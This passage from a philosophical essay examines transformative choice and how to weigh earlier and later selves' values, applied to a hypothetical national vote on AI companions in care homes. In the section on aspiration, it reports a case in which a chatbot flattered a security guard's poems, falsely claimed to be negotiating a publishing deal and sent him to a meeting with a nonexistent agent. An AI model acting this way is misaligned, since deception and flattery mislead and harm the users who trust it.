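In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a 2021 post on the blog Open for Debate, he describes a person as a collective of selves with different values. The present self runs the collective for a while and then hands over to the next. He has also compared this to running a university department, where colleagues take turns as head. The head may favour their own projects a little but has to consider everyone else's. On this picture, choosing for oneself resembles choosing for a family or a parish council, so one can borrow methods from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences.

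Pettigrew combines the values of a person's earlier and later selves but not their beliefs, because all beliefs aim at the truth and a careful chooser has already taken account of any evidence about what she will later believe. Her other selves could complain if she consulted only her own wishes, but not if she acted on her own best estimate of the chance of rain.

The value of an option *a* is then

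V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × [*w*₁U₁(*s*) + *w*₂U₂(*s*) + … + *w*ₙUₙ(*s*)]

where *s* is one complete way things might turn out, including what the person will value at each time. U₁(*s*) is how good that outcome is by the values she holds at the first of those times, U₂(*s*) by the values she holds at the second, and so on. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and they may differ from one outcome to another. She averages the scores within each outcome, multiplies each average by the probability she now gives that outcome, and adds up the results. For someone whose values never change, this is ordinary expected value.

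His running example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than deciding things for herself, and she scores the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. Conservation work would leave her values as they are, but police work would probably make her value conformity more, and she would then score the police job at 10. If *w* is the weight on her present self, the police job is worth 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*) and the conservation job is worth 5 whatever the weight. She should join the police if *w* is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

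### The vote at different weights

The country's vote has the same structure. If it stays as it is, people's values don't change, so the earlier and later selves both score the outcome at 60. If it adopts companions, the earlier selves score that outcome at 30 and the later ones at 80. With a weight of *w* on the earlier values, adopting is worth

30*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 80 − 50*w*

which is more than 60 only when *w* is below 0.4.

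| Weight on earlier values | Staying | Adopting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | Stay |
| 0.5 | 60 | 55 | Stay |
| 0.4 | 60 | 60 | Tie |
| 0.25 | 60 | 67.5 | Adopt |
| 0 | 60 | 80 | Adopt |

So a voter who thinks that earlier and later values matter equally should vote against companions, even though later people would favour them by 60 points and present people oppose them by only 30. This is because the calculation leaves out the 20 that people who had lived with companions would give to the old arrangements, since those people will never exist if the country votes no. Whether people who may never exist should have a say is a separate dispute, as is how much weight a whole generation deserves.

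The method also gives an answer when people would regret either choice. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it she will always wish she had. To use invented scores, suppose she rates writing it at 70 now and would rate it at 40 afterwards, and rates not writing it at 50 throughout. If her present standards have weight *w*, writing is worth 40 + 30*w*, so she should write the novel if *w* is above one third.

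When future values are uncertain, this view weights each possible future self by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified example in which 95% of new parents would rather be childless again, so a person who has a child has a 95% chance of wishing she hadn't. In the earlier survey of countries with companions, the later selves' average score was 59, so adopting is worth 30*w* + 59(1 − *w*), which is less than the 60 for not adopting whatever the weight. If the survey had found a 0.9 chance of an 80 and a 0.1 chance of a 10, the average would be 73, and adopting would be better if *w* were below about 0.3. Better surveys can therefore change which choice is better on this view, though they can't establish what *w* should be.

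### What gives a self its weight

Pettigrew's reasons for giving weight to future selves are close to moral ones. The present self owes later selves some consideration because they will have to live with its choices, though it may also favour itself to some degree. Drawing on Derek Parfit's work on what connects a person to their own past and future, he argues that people can give more weight to selves whose outlook is closer to their present one. If so, the more a technology changes people's values, the less weight they need to give the changed values when deciding whether to adopt it.

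These considerations don't settle exact weights, and he doesn't claim they do. Two voters could agree on all the scores, choose weights of 0.3 and 0.5, and reasonably vote on opposite sides. With the formula, they can at least see that they disagree about whether *w* is above or below 0.4.

Many philosophers think past preferences should carry no weight. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Parfit had wanted to be a poet when he was younger, but didn't think he should spend his late twenties on poetry once he no longer wanted to. Pettigrew makes an exception for past selves who made sacrifices that benefit the present one. Suppose a woman saves all her life to leave money to her family, develops dementia, and now wants to leave it to a charity that a carer has told her about. Her earlier selves built up the estate, so their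 wishes should have some weight in deciding what happens to it.

The exception has limits. A lifelong atheist might leave written instructions that he is to receive no religious rites, then ask for a priest on his deathbed. Even if his earlier selves sacrificed the comfort of belief, it isn't obvious that this puts him under any obligation. He never asked for the sacrifice, but that can't be the whole explanation, because people who benefit from other people's taxes have a duty to pay their own, although they never asked anyone else to pay. Pettigrew leaves open exactly which sacrifices create obligations.

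He also disputes the idea that dementia makes a person's new wishes count for less. Someone with advanced dementia may misjudge what her choices will lead to, and carers can help her with that, but he thinks her new ends are as legitimate as her old ones. A country that applied the same principle to companions could not dismiss people's later values on the grounds that the people were diminished, though it could check whether they knew how the companions worked.

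Giving weight to past selves would count against companions, since people in the past presumably shared the voters' preference for human carers. A voter who gives a weight of 0.3 to present values and 0.7 to later ones scores adopting at 65 and votes for it. If she moves 0.15 from later values to past ones, past and present values together get 0.45 of the weight, and both score adopting at 30. Adopting then scores 57.5, and she votes against it.

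### Nudges

Governments also steer people into life-changing decisions. In *Nudging for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew considers the rule that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Like Paul and Sunstein, he objects that a nudge can produce the approval meant to justify it. If a government nudged him into adopting a child while he still preferred to be child-free, he would love the child and be glad he was nudged, perhaps even if the government had used subliminal messages or emotional blackmail.

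He shows that requiring approval both before and after the nudge doesn't fix the problem either, using a case that he and the philosopher Krister Bykvist each describe. Suppose that someone now scores being a parent at 80 and being child-free at 75, but would score them at 20 and 10 if she became a parent (the numbers are not his). A nudge toward parenthood passes the test because she prefers parenthood at both times, but it leads her into a life that she will value at 20.

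His post ends without a better test, but in a 2023 article he used the weighted-sum view to supply one. On that view, parenthood is worth 80*w* + 20(1 − *w*) to her, where *w* is the weight she gives her present self. Staying child-free would leave her values unchanged and is worth 75. At equal weights parenthood is worth only 50, and it exceeds 75 only if *w* is above about 0.92. Asking for approval misses this because approval compares the two options at one time, while the change in her values lowers the value of both.

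The weighted sum is harder to use for a policy that covers many people. Suppose the government makes companions the default in care homes and lets residents opt out. If every resident would score the options as the voters do, the default suits only those who give their earlier values a weight below 0.4, and the government cannot observe these weights. The scores also do not distinguish a fair nudge from emotional blackmail that leads to the same result, so a limit on methods of influence would have to come from a separate principle.

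### Why an average

A person could combine the scores in other ways, for instance by taking the median or the highest. Pettigrew defends averaging with what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation, under which a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines. The scores for staying and adopting can be plotted as points, (60, 30) for the earlier selves and (20, 80) for the later ones. Taking the higher score for each option gives (60, 80), which is 50 units from the earlier selves and 40 from the later ones. The simple average, (40, 55), is about 32 units from each, so it is a better compromise for both.

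He proves that whenever a combination is not a weighted average, some other combination is closer to every self, and that no combination is closer to every self than a weighted average is. The proof requires measuring disagreement as straight-line distance, which he derives from five conditions. One is that the distance between two people stays the same when they consider a new option and give it the same score. Another is that a person moves away from someone she agrees with if she swaps her scores for two options, reversing their order. A critic could reject the conclusion by rejecting one of the five conditions.

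He also finds support in existing practice. Expected value is an average of possible values weighted by their probabilities. In a summary of the project for the University of Bristol, he compares his task to combining climate scientists' estimates of future sea levels, where averaging is the most popular method. The comparison is imperfect because the scientists are all estimating one quantity in the same units, whereas the earlier and later selves aren't estimating anything, and it isn't clear that a point on one self's scale is worth the same as a point on the other's.

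### Halving the later scale

Suppose that it isn't, and that the later scores should all be half as large. People who have lived with companions would score adopting at 40 and staying at 10. They would prefer companions just as before, and would make all the same choices. But adopting would now be worth

30*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 40 − 10*w*

which can never be more than 40. Staying is worth 60, so adoption loses whatever the weights. If each later point were instead worth one and a half earlier points, the 80 would become 120 and adoption would win with *w* below two thirds.

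The usual method of measuring how much people value things cannot determine which of these scales is right. The method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is based on the risks people will take. On a scale where a voter's worst outcome scores 0 and her best scores 100, staying scores 60 if she finds it exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. But these endpoints are arbitrary, and a scale from 0 to 50 would represent her wishes equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Pettigrew compares the danger of combining values measured on different scales to finding the Earth's average temperature from northern readings in Celsius and southern ones in Fahrenheit.

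Where we put zero on the scale matters too. If we subtract 25 from both later scores, adopting falls to 55 and staying to −5. The gap is still 60 points, but adopting is now worth 55 − 25*w* and can't beat staying, which is still worth 60. In many group decisions the zero makes no difference, because the same people score every option, and adding a constant to one person's scores raises all the options equally. Here the people who have lived with companions score only one of the two outcomes, so adding 10 points to all their scores would raise the value of adopting and leave staying at 60.

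### Matching intervals

So the weighted-sum view requires a common scale, with the same unit and zero for every self. To find one, Pettigrew considers several methods that economists and philosophers have suggested for comparing people or moral theories.

The economist John Harsanyi thought that a person could put herself in other people's places and rank the results, for example by asking whether it is better to be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another. To use this method, a voter would have to judge whether being her present self in an understaffed home is better than being her changed self with a companion. Paul argues that people can't put themselves in the place of a transformed self, and Pettigrew doubts that they can do it accurately enough.

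Scoring everyone's worst outcome 0 and their best 1 would make the scores depend on what people can imagine. If Michael imagined a torture worse than any he had considered before, it would become his new 0, and every outcome between it and his best, such as eating a lemon ice cream, would score higher.

The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested putting rival moral theories on a common scale by finding two outcomes on which they agree. This method would not work for comparing Aneri's values before and after she joins the police, even though she prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla and would go on liking each as much as before. The outcomes she has to score are whole lives, which include her career. After joining, she would value every life as an officer more than she used to and every other life less, so no outcome would keep its old score. At most, she could say that the gap between chocolate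 and vanilla was the same size, which would fix the unit of her scale but not its zero.

Pettigrew's own solution is to compare a change over time with a gap at one time:

U₂(*a*) − U₁(*a*) = U₁(*b*) − U₁(*c*)

Suppose a person judges that her opinion of outcome *a* has risen by exactly as much as the difference in value she used to see between *b* and *c*. Two such judgments, about different outcomes, are enough to fix the unit and the zero for comparing her earlier and later values.

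Suppose that a resident who has had a companion for ten years scores companions at 60 and the old understaffed homes at 30, on a scale of her own. She remembers how she used to see things and makes two comparisons:

- Her opinion of companions has risen by as much as the gap she once saw between an understaffed home, which she scored at 60, and one with no carers at night, which she scored at 10. That is 50 points, so companions have gone from 30 to 80 on her old scale.
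- Her opinion of the understaffed home has fallen by as much as the gap she once saw between a home with plenty of nurses, at 95, and one with barely enough, at 55. That is 40 points, so the home has gone from 60 to 20.

Doubling any of her present scores and subtracting 40 converts it to the old scale. Her 60 for companions becomes 80, and a 50 for something else becomes 60.

Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such judgments, because they only have to compare differences in the intensity of their desires, not report how intense any desire is in absolute terms. But a resident's current values might distort her memory of how lonely the old homes had seemed to her, and she would then get the conversion wrong. The voters also need the conversion before they choose, so they would have to get it from countries that already had companions, and from people old enough to have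 held the earlier values as adults.

There is evidence of this difficulty. After a serious medical diagnosis, people often report a sharp fall in well-being and then, fairly soon, a return to about their former level. Pettigrew's 2018 manuscript mentions the explanation that patients have discovered how bad things can get, and so give the old number to a situation they value less. In 2023 he suggested another, that people with few options pay closer attention to what is good in each, which a busy lawyer rarely does, and come to value it more. The survey answers would be the same either way. Either explanation could also apply to a resident's 80, and if the first is right, adoption might never be the better choice.

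### How much detail to include

The result can also depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes, an objection Pettigrew adapts from Matthias Hild's work on group decisions. Suppose that half the companions flatter people and half are frank, and that residents can't tell which kind they have. Residents with flatterers would come to score flattery at 100 and frankness at 0, and those with frank companions would come to score them the other way round. Voters today score both kinds at 30.

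If the voters describe the outcome simply as "companions", each later resident scores it at 50, the average for someone who thinks the two kinds equally likely. Adopting is then worth at most 50, and the country should refuse. But if the voters describe it as "flattering companions or frank ones", every resident turns out to have the kind that he scores at 100. Adopting is then worth 100 − 70*w*, and the country should adopt them if *w* is below 4/7.

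Pettigrew answers that people should describe outcomes in enough detail to cover everything any of their selves will ever care about. Beyond that point, more detail changes nothing. In this example, the rule favours the finer description, and so adoption. The rule is demanding for a new technology, because voters would have to list in advance whatever people might come to care about after living with it.

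### Strangers and merely possible people

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objected in 2022 that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves as third parties. Someone deciding whether to become a parent wants to know whether she can see a parent's life as her own. If she weighs her future self's wishes as a committee member weighs a colleague's, she sets aside what made the choice difficult. The encyclopedia also records the objection that the method assumes selves can be meaningfully compared, and cites research on how disabled people judge their own welfare as a sign that such comparisons are hard to make.

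Pettigrew would probably accept much of the first description but deny that it is a criticism. He thinks there is no core or real person for a later self to betray, and that many lives are jumbles of different selves and no worse for that. David Hume held a similar view, as did the early Buddhists on some readings. The objection is weaker when applied to the vote, because many of the people who would live with companions in forty years really are third parties to today's voters.

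In 2015 R. A. Briggs proposed giving priority to the preferences a person actually has over those they would have had if they had chosen differently. Present preferences get no priority over future ones. One way to apply this to the vote is to score both options by the values people actually hold over time. If the country adopts companions, people hold today's values and then the later ones. At equal weights, adopting scores 55 and staying scores 40, because the later values, which give staying only 20, now count. If the country stays as it is, people only ever hold today's values, and staying wins by 60 to 30.

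This makes the scales easier to compare, because the same people now score both options. The position of zero no longer matters, although the unit still does. But the voters don't know which values they will have until they vote. If they give the earlier values a weight above two thirds, adopting would score worse than staying even by the combined values of a country that had adopted, so they should stay. With any lower weight, whichever option they choose will turn out better by the values they actually have. Pettigrew's method avoids this problem by scoring each outcome only by the values of the people who would live in it, so he has to fix the zero as well as the unit.

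## The view that the choice needs something other than calculation

The views described so far all compare scores but differ on whose scores should count. Other philosophers think that people facing a transformative choice need a different way of choosing, at least when the scores are missing or don't settle the matter. Paul recommends choosing for the sake of discovery, and Ullmann-Margalit recommends avoiding sudden and irreversible change. Chang thinks that people can create a reason for an option by committing themselves to it, and Callard thinks that they can work towards a value before they fully grasp it. Their advice doesn't provide scores for the vote on AI companions, and because they wrote mainly about individuals, a legislature may not be able to use it.

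### Choosing in order to find out

Paul accepts that a couple can't decide whether to have a child based on what parenthood would be like for them, because they can't know that beforehand. But they can know whether they want to discover what life as a parent is like and who they would become by living it, and she suggests they decide by that. She calls this choosing on the basis of revelation. On her view, someone who cares more about the discovery than about keeping the life they know should have the child.

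Paul's proposal still involves calculation. As Chang explains, the couple can't put a value on the experience, but they can put one on knowing what it is like, and they choose whichever option they value more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposal makes the choice rational because it follows a preference the couple already have. The choice is also authentic because they want to learn about their own life. They don't need to survey other parents or accurately imagine parenthood.

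Curiosity seems a poor reason to have a child, however, since the child has to live with the result. Paul could reply that choosing out of self-interest ignores the child just as much, so the complaint is a moral one and does not count against revelation in particular. Chang, by contrast, finds it odd to treat having a child as a choice about which experience to have, and odder still to treat it as a choice about what to know. Most would-be parents want a child and gain the knowledge as a result.

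Valuing revelation for its own sake also can't help someone choose between two transformations because, as Callard objects, it gives no reason to value one revelation above another. Someone torn between becoming a parent and entering a monastery would discover something either way. The country could face the same problem if the alternative to companions were a law requiring every eighteen-year-old to spend a year caring for the old, which might also change what a generation cares about. Voters who wanted to discover something new would have a reason to support both proposals but no way to rank them.

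A vote for the sake of discovery has a worse problem, because the majority would commit people who had no wish to discover anything. Care home residents would bear most of the burden of satisfying other people's curiosity. A legislature could avoid this by letting each resident decide. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, who thinks people have a moral duty not to interfere with the "autonomous self-making" of others who choose transformative experiences. On that principle, the country should neither ban companions nor impose them. But individual choice protects everyone only if one resident's choice doesn't limit the others' options. If most residents took companions and the homes then dismissed their carers, the remaining residents would lose the life they had chosen to keep.

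### Softening the break

In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit wrote that people adopt their most basic standards "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". She and the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser had suggested in 1977 that people may simply pick even their values, as a shopper picks a box of corn flakes. Someone who cited their values as the reason for holding them would be arguing in a circle.

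Ullmann-Margalit suggested that where people cannot be rational, in the sense of finding the best option, they can still be reasonable. Big decisions are hard because they break the continuity of a life and cannot be undone, so a reasonable person tries to make the change less abrupt and easier to reverse. A couple thinking of marriage, for example, can move in together first, so that their lives change less abruptly and either of them can still leave.

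Of the four proposals, this one is the easiest to turn into law. Voters can follow it without predicting their later values or agreeing on how much those values should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to prison sentences, which a judge imposes without knowing who the prisoner will become. On this approach, life in prison should differ less sharply from life outside, and prisoners should have a real chance of early parole. A country that followed the advice on companions might start with night calls and keep training human carers. Whether a society can turn back from a technology is a separate question.

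Some decisions can't be made in stages, such as becoming a vampire through a single bite. When a decision can be, making it that way can do harm. In the earlier sequence of three votes, each vote was right by the values of the people voting at the time, but the country ended up with an arrangement that today's voters score at 30. Because the change was gradual, it was harder for anyone to notice that they were making a big decision, so the country drifted when it could have opted. Being able to reverse a change therefore matters more than starting it gradually, but it helps only if people still want to reverse it.

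Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that by then he will have lost his ideals and will not want them back. As Chang tells the story, Parfit's solution is for the nobleman to sign a contract that gives the money to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and for her to promise never to revoke it. This is the opposite of keeping one's options open. Christine Korsgaard objects that it puts the wife in an impossible position, since she must wrong either the young husband or the old one. A court would face much the same difficulty if it enforced an old ban on companions against a population that had come to want them.

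Chang also doubts that Ullmann-Margalit's advice is an alternative to calculation. Decision theorists could adopt a rule that people who expect an option to change their preferences should wait, or divide the choice into smaller ones. The advice would then still stand, but it would no longer show that rational choice has a limit.

### Committing oneself

Chang herself is interested in cases where making the choice changes the chooser, whatever happens next. One of her examples is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up a luxurious life to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone. On Chang's account, the surgeon may have changed who she is before she treats her first patient there.

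The account depends on a distinction between two sources of reasons. A parent has a reason to buy a toy her child wants because the toy would make the child happy. Chang calls this a given reason, since it doesn't depend on the parent's will. But the parent may also have committed herself to the child's needs, and Chang thinks this commitment creates a further reason, which she calls will-based.

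If people could always create reasons in this way, they could justify anything. G. A. Cohen pointed out that a Mafioso could then give himself a reason to shoot off an enemy's kneecaps just by deciding to do it. Chang answers that given reasons come first, and that a commitment can settle a choice only when those reasons don't settle it. If having a child would make someone suicidal, she can't make it the right choice by committing herself to it.

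Given reasons run out when two options are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang uses a small improvement to tell parity from equality. Suppose that someone finds having a child neither better nor worse than remaining childless, and then learns that she would have a part-time nanny. If the options had been equal, the nanny would make having a child better. If she is still undecided, they were on a par. She can now commit herself to something distinctive about one option, such as the bond between parent and child, and she then has most reason to choose it. She could also drift into parenthood because her friends are having children, or "plump" for it arbitrarily. In either case parenthood might change her just as much, but the change would happen to her and not be something she did.

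This account explains how two people with the same evidence and similar circumstances can decide differently without either making a mistake. Its weakness is its claim that the will can create reasons. A sceptic will say that the surgeon has the same reasons as before and has only stopped deliberating. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang asks how anyone can create a reason by willing it, and finds that appeals to social practices, normative principles, human interests or values do not explain it adequately.

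The voters deciding on companions may not be able to use this power. If only their present values count, staying scores 60 and adopting scores 30, so their given reasons have not run out. The options might be on a par for voters who think that neither present nor later values have priority, but a single score for each option could not represent parity. On the weighted-sum view, staying is worth 60 at any weight, because people's values would not change, and adopting is also worth 60 if present values get a weight of 0.4. Raising the later score for adopting from 80 to 81 would then make adopting better, but voters who find the options on a par would still find them on a par.

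Chang advises people whose options are on a par to stop looking for further facts that would show one to be better, because there are none. This could help a legislature that might otherwise commission surveys indefinitely. But options that are on a par can look just like options that nobody has studied properly. The small-improvement test doesn't always distinguish the two cases, because someone who knows very little about two options may also have no preference after one is slightly improved. It is also unclear, on Chang's account, why the majority's commitment to companions should give a reason to a citizen who voted against them, since she has not put her will behind them. The commitment might do so if the country had a will of its own, which depends on who the collective chooser is.

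### Learning to value something

Callard's chapter *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) discusses people who set out to appreciate classical music. A novice can't yet hear what is good in it, or she would not need to learn, but she must see something in it to have a reason to start. Callard says she acts on a *proleptic* reason, a provisional reason that points to a value she does not yet fully grasp. She knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. She is not being irrational, even though her wish may be so weak that she has to bribe herself with chocolate to keep listening.

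Aspiration avoids one difficulty with revelation, because the novice wants to appreciate music, not just to discover something. Callard also thinks that even parenthood is less abrupt than Paul supposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would-be parents often spend a long time thinking and learning about parenthood, so the decision is part of a longer process of change. On this view, they can choose rationally and authentically without knowing what being a parent will be like, because they have thought about who they hope to become.

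This account covers fewer cases than Paul's problem does. A woman who becomes a parent by accident did not aspire to be one, and a resident whose care home replaced its staff overnight did not aspire to that change. The dim sense that something is worth having can also be wrong. The follower of a charlatan feels that he is getting closer to something important, just as the music student does, and the people best placed to reassure him are those who have already changed.

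A society can aspire to a new value only if some of its members already care about it. Margaret Sanger and other campaigners had wanted what the pill offered for decades before it existed, so when it arrived, some people could already say what it was for. If some residents and nurses already sensed that the bond between a person and a companion was worth having, a legislature could let them explore it and see whether their appreciation deepened. That trial would be more informative than one that assigned companions to people who saw no value in them, but it would still not give other citizens a proleptic reason of their own. And if nobody yet has any inkling of the values a technology would lead to, nobody can aspire to them.

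People also need help to aspire. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, draws on the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who thinks people learn to imagine and pursue a future through institutions, role models and chances to experiment, all of which are unevenly distributed. Ji argues that AI systems now shape which futures seem desirable and within reach, so people may believe they are opting when they are drifting. In one of Ji's cases, a security guard in Guangdong spent months sharing his poems with a chatbot, which praised them, claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who never came.

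The guard already wanted to be a poet, and the chatbot deceived him about the facts, so the case doesn't show that AI changed his values. But it shows how much a person's sense of what they could become may depend on whoever encourages them. A legislature that heard from citizens eager to have AI companions in schools would have reason to ask whether they wanted this before they began talking to one.

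### Enhancements that nobody can rationally choose

Callard, Chang and Paul all think that people can choose a transformation rationally. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, argue that in some cases they can't. Defenders of radical enhancement usually present it as the rational course, so the argument would undermine their case even if enhancement turned out well. It has three premises:

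1. A choice is rational only if the person considers enough relevant information.
2. Nobody can obtain enough information about a transformative experience before choosing it.
3. Some human enhancements are, or lead to, transformative experiences.

It follows that some enhancements are impossible to choose rationally.

They illustrate the need for information with a game show in which a contestant has to pick whichever of two boxes contains more money. One box is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise, while the other is purple and shiny and makes a loud one. She has plenty of information, but none of it helps her choose. If the host tells her that purple boxes always contain more, she can choose rationally.

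To support the second premise, Lyreskog and McKeown contrast learning to swim with seeing the Earth from space. Someone who has never swum can learn enough to decide by watching swimmers. Astronauts often report a profound change in how they see humanity and their own place in it, known as the overview effect. Their reports have much in common, but Lyreskog and McKeown think that people cannot know from reading them what the change would mean for themselves. Reactions also differ. Buzz Aldrin, one of the first people on the Moon, came home feeling that no project was worth devoting himself to, and struggled with alcoholism for years.

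The third premise concerns technologies that do not yet exist. People who have lost a limb can describe what that is like, but nobody has ever had an IQ of 500 or shared a mind with others through linked brains. Lyreskog and McKeown also discuss proposals to make people care about all of humanity as much as their own families. They compare this to a person without a conscience acquiring one, and quote someone diagnosed with psychopathy who feels emotions at zero to two on a dial where most people feel them at seven or eight.

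Some evidence fits the third premise. In *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, Tubig and Klein describe interviews with people at risk of dementia, all of whom had a close relative with the condition. Participants watched short videos of imaginary brain devices that would, for example, improve memory. They could usually discuss the ethics of enhancement in general, but some found it hard to imagine being enhanced themselves. Tubig and Klein suggest that this may be because enhancement is transformative, rather than because of a flaw in their method. The finding is early, the devices were imaginary, and a memory aid would be a much smaller change than an IQ of 500. The interviews also suggest that people can have views about whether a technology is acceptable without being able to imagine using it.

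The second premise is the weakest. The host's tip was enough for the contestant although she never saw inside the box, and thousands of satisfied customers likewise give Mary a good reason to enter the Mystery Closet without knowing what happens there. Lyreskog and McKeown would presumably reply that a transformative experience also changes the values by which one would judge it, so no tip could be enough. That is a stronger reason to doubt the choice than ignorance, but it applies only where personal values change a great deal. The premise is much more plausible for an enhancement that nobody has ever had, because there are no satisfied customers to consult.

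They also allow that someone might rationally choose enhancement to explore new states of mind, which is close to what Paul calls choosing for revelation. They find that enhancement's defenders rarely give this reason, and instead promise longer lives, better judgement or the survival of humanity.

They say their argument concerns rationality as judged by a person's own values and preferences. They distinguish this from social rationality, which concerns what is good for society, though they think the lack of personal grounds also casts doubt on the social case. That doubt often seems slight. A country can have good reason to raise an army even though no recruit knows what war will be like for him, and it can likewise have good reason to want night calls answered. The recruits' ignorance matters more to whether they can consent than to whether the country needs an army.

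Lyreskog and McKeown also doubt that governments should prohibit transformative enhancements, since people are free to become parents and to travel to the Moon. They recommend better support for people deciding, modelled on parents' groups and on the shared decision-making that some countries are developing for people with dementia. A legislature could require such support for every resident offered a companion. It would work best once former users could take part, because the help in a parents' group comes mainly from other parents.

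## Whether a society can be transformed as a person can

Paul's problem is about one person who makes a choice, changes because of it, and lives with the result. When a country votes on AI companions, the people who vote, the people who change and the people who live with the result need not be the same. Philosophers have written a great deal about transformative choices and about how groups decide, but very little about whether Paul's problem carries over to a society. Writers who apply it to politics or technology tend to move from individuals to groups without asking what difference that makes.

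The claim that companions had transformed a country could mean that many of its citizens had each come to care about different things than before. It could also mean that the country's shared norms and institutions had changed, whatever its citizens privately felt, or that the country itself, as a body that can form aims and act on them, had new aims. Any of these could happen without the others, and different parts of Paul's problem apply to each.

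### Many people changing at once

An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, written during the COVID-19 lockdowns, treats the pandemic as a transformative experience that people underwent together. It applies Paul's two conditions for such an experience. People learned things they could not have known otherwise, such as how it feels to dread having accidentally touched a park gate, and many reconsidered what mattered to them. Some stopped buying new clothes, and some decided that delivery drivers and supermarket staff served their communities better than people in more prestigious jobs.

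The evidence for the second kind of change is thin because it is largely what people wrote and vowed during lockdown. Someone who goes without restaurants for four months may come out with the same tastes as before. The essay also describes pessimists who expected people to forget their new neighbourliness as soon as they felt safe.

Its better point is that people can live through the same event and experience it differently. Some younger people thought of the virus as a nuisance, while people at high risk stayed indoors for more than ten weeks without even a daily walk. Some enjoyed a slower life, and others lost someone they loved. Any transformations happened to individuals, even though the conditions were shared.

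In this sense, Paul's problem still applies in full, but there are many cases of it instead of one, and an average can hide the individual changes. Suppose half of a country's citizens came to value human company more because they had lost it, and the other half came to value it less because they no longer needed it. A survey might find no change in the average, although everyone's values had changed.

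*Can We Make Rational Decisions to Transition to Justice?*, a post on a political philosophy blog, applies Paul's argument to citizens moving from autocracy to democracy. If living in a democracy is unlike anything they have known, they can't tell whether they will value it, and so, on Paul's reasoning, they can't rationally choose it. The post offers several ways out:

- Citizens may already have made decisions democratically in their families or with their neighbours, and can judge from that.
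- They can look for countries that began with similar social, cultural and economic conditions, and ask how people there found the change.
- They may have reasons that don't depend on what democracy will be like for them. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that democracy promotes human rights, which people have a duty to secure for one another.

The comparison with other countries requires someone to decide which similarities matter. Sarah Moss raised the same difficulty about predicting how a birth will go. The appeal to duty is stronger, and it especially suits collective choices because the choosers are mostly deciding for others. A voter may owe old people prompt help at night, whatever having a companion would be like for her. But this appeal only deals with voters' ignorance of what companions would be like. If living with companions would also change what people think they owe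 the old, voters still have to decide whether their present view of that duty should prevail.

Allen's *Transformative experiences in political life* (2017) also applies Paul's idea to politics. In a blog post that draws on the article, Allen finds it liberating that nobody can be certain how a transformative political choice will turn out, because people who feel unqualified then have less reason to leave politics to those who seem sure of themselves. This is a good argument for letting more people vote on companions, but it doesn't help them decide how to vote.

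### When the rules change

Norms and institutions can change while everyone's private values stay the same. Suppose inspectors now rate care homes by how many hours a day residents spend with another person, but ten years after artificial companions arrive, they rate them by how quickly a person or machine answers a call. A home that replaced its carers with companions would fail the old inspection and pass the new one. This could happen without any inspector changing her mind, if a committee had rewritten the checklist to suit the way homes had come to operate.

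Only half of Paul's problem applies here. The country's earlier and later standards conflict, and adopting the technology helped produce the later one. But a checklist has no experiences, so predicting what inspectors will measure in ten years is ordinary political forecasting. The forecast may be badly wrong, but nobody needs to have lived through the change to make it.

Changed norms do affect individuals in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who has written about disability, for the point that people build their self-image from what their society offers. "Brave inspiration" is a self-image readily available to disabled people, while "thriving person in an unconventional body" is not, which the encyclopedia counts as an injustice. In a country used to companions, an old man who would rather wait an hour for a nurse might find "difficult"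 the only description available to him and come to see himself that way. The change in norms would then have changed him personally. The norms could also outlast him and pass to people who never held the old ones, as ideas about women's work seem to have done after the plough came into use.

### The country as an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Roughly, a group is an agent if it can form beliefs and aims, act on them, and keep them consistent enough to do so. A court, company or state can meet this standard, but people in a bus queue can't.

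Their argument relies on cases in which majority voting produces inconsistent results. For example, a legislature might have three parties of equal size that all agree the country should adopt companions if, and only if, they are safe and affordable.

| | Companions are safe | Companions are affordable | Adopt them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party B | Yes | No | No |
| Party C | No | Yes | No |
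| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each party's views are consistent, but the majority positions contradict one another. A state that followed the majority on every question would hold that companions were safe and affordable, that it should adopt them if they were, and that it shouldn't adopt them. To act coherently, it has to overrule the majority on at least one question. It might vote only on safety and cost and then adopt companions, even though two of the three parties oppose adopting them. List and Pettit conclude that a group's point of view cannot simply be what most of its members think on each question.

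The case also shows that a new policy doesn't necessarily reflect new values. If the legislature used to vote on whether to adopt companions and now votes on safety and cost separately, the state will go from rejecting companions to adopting them without anyone changing their mind.

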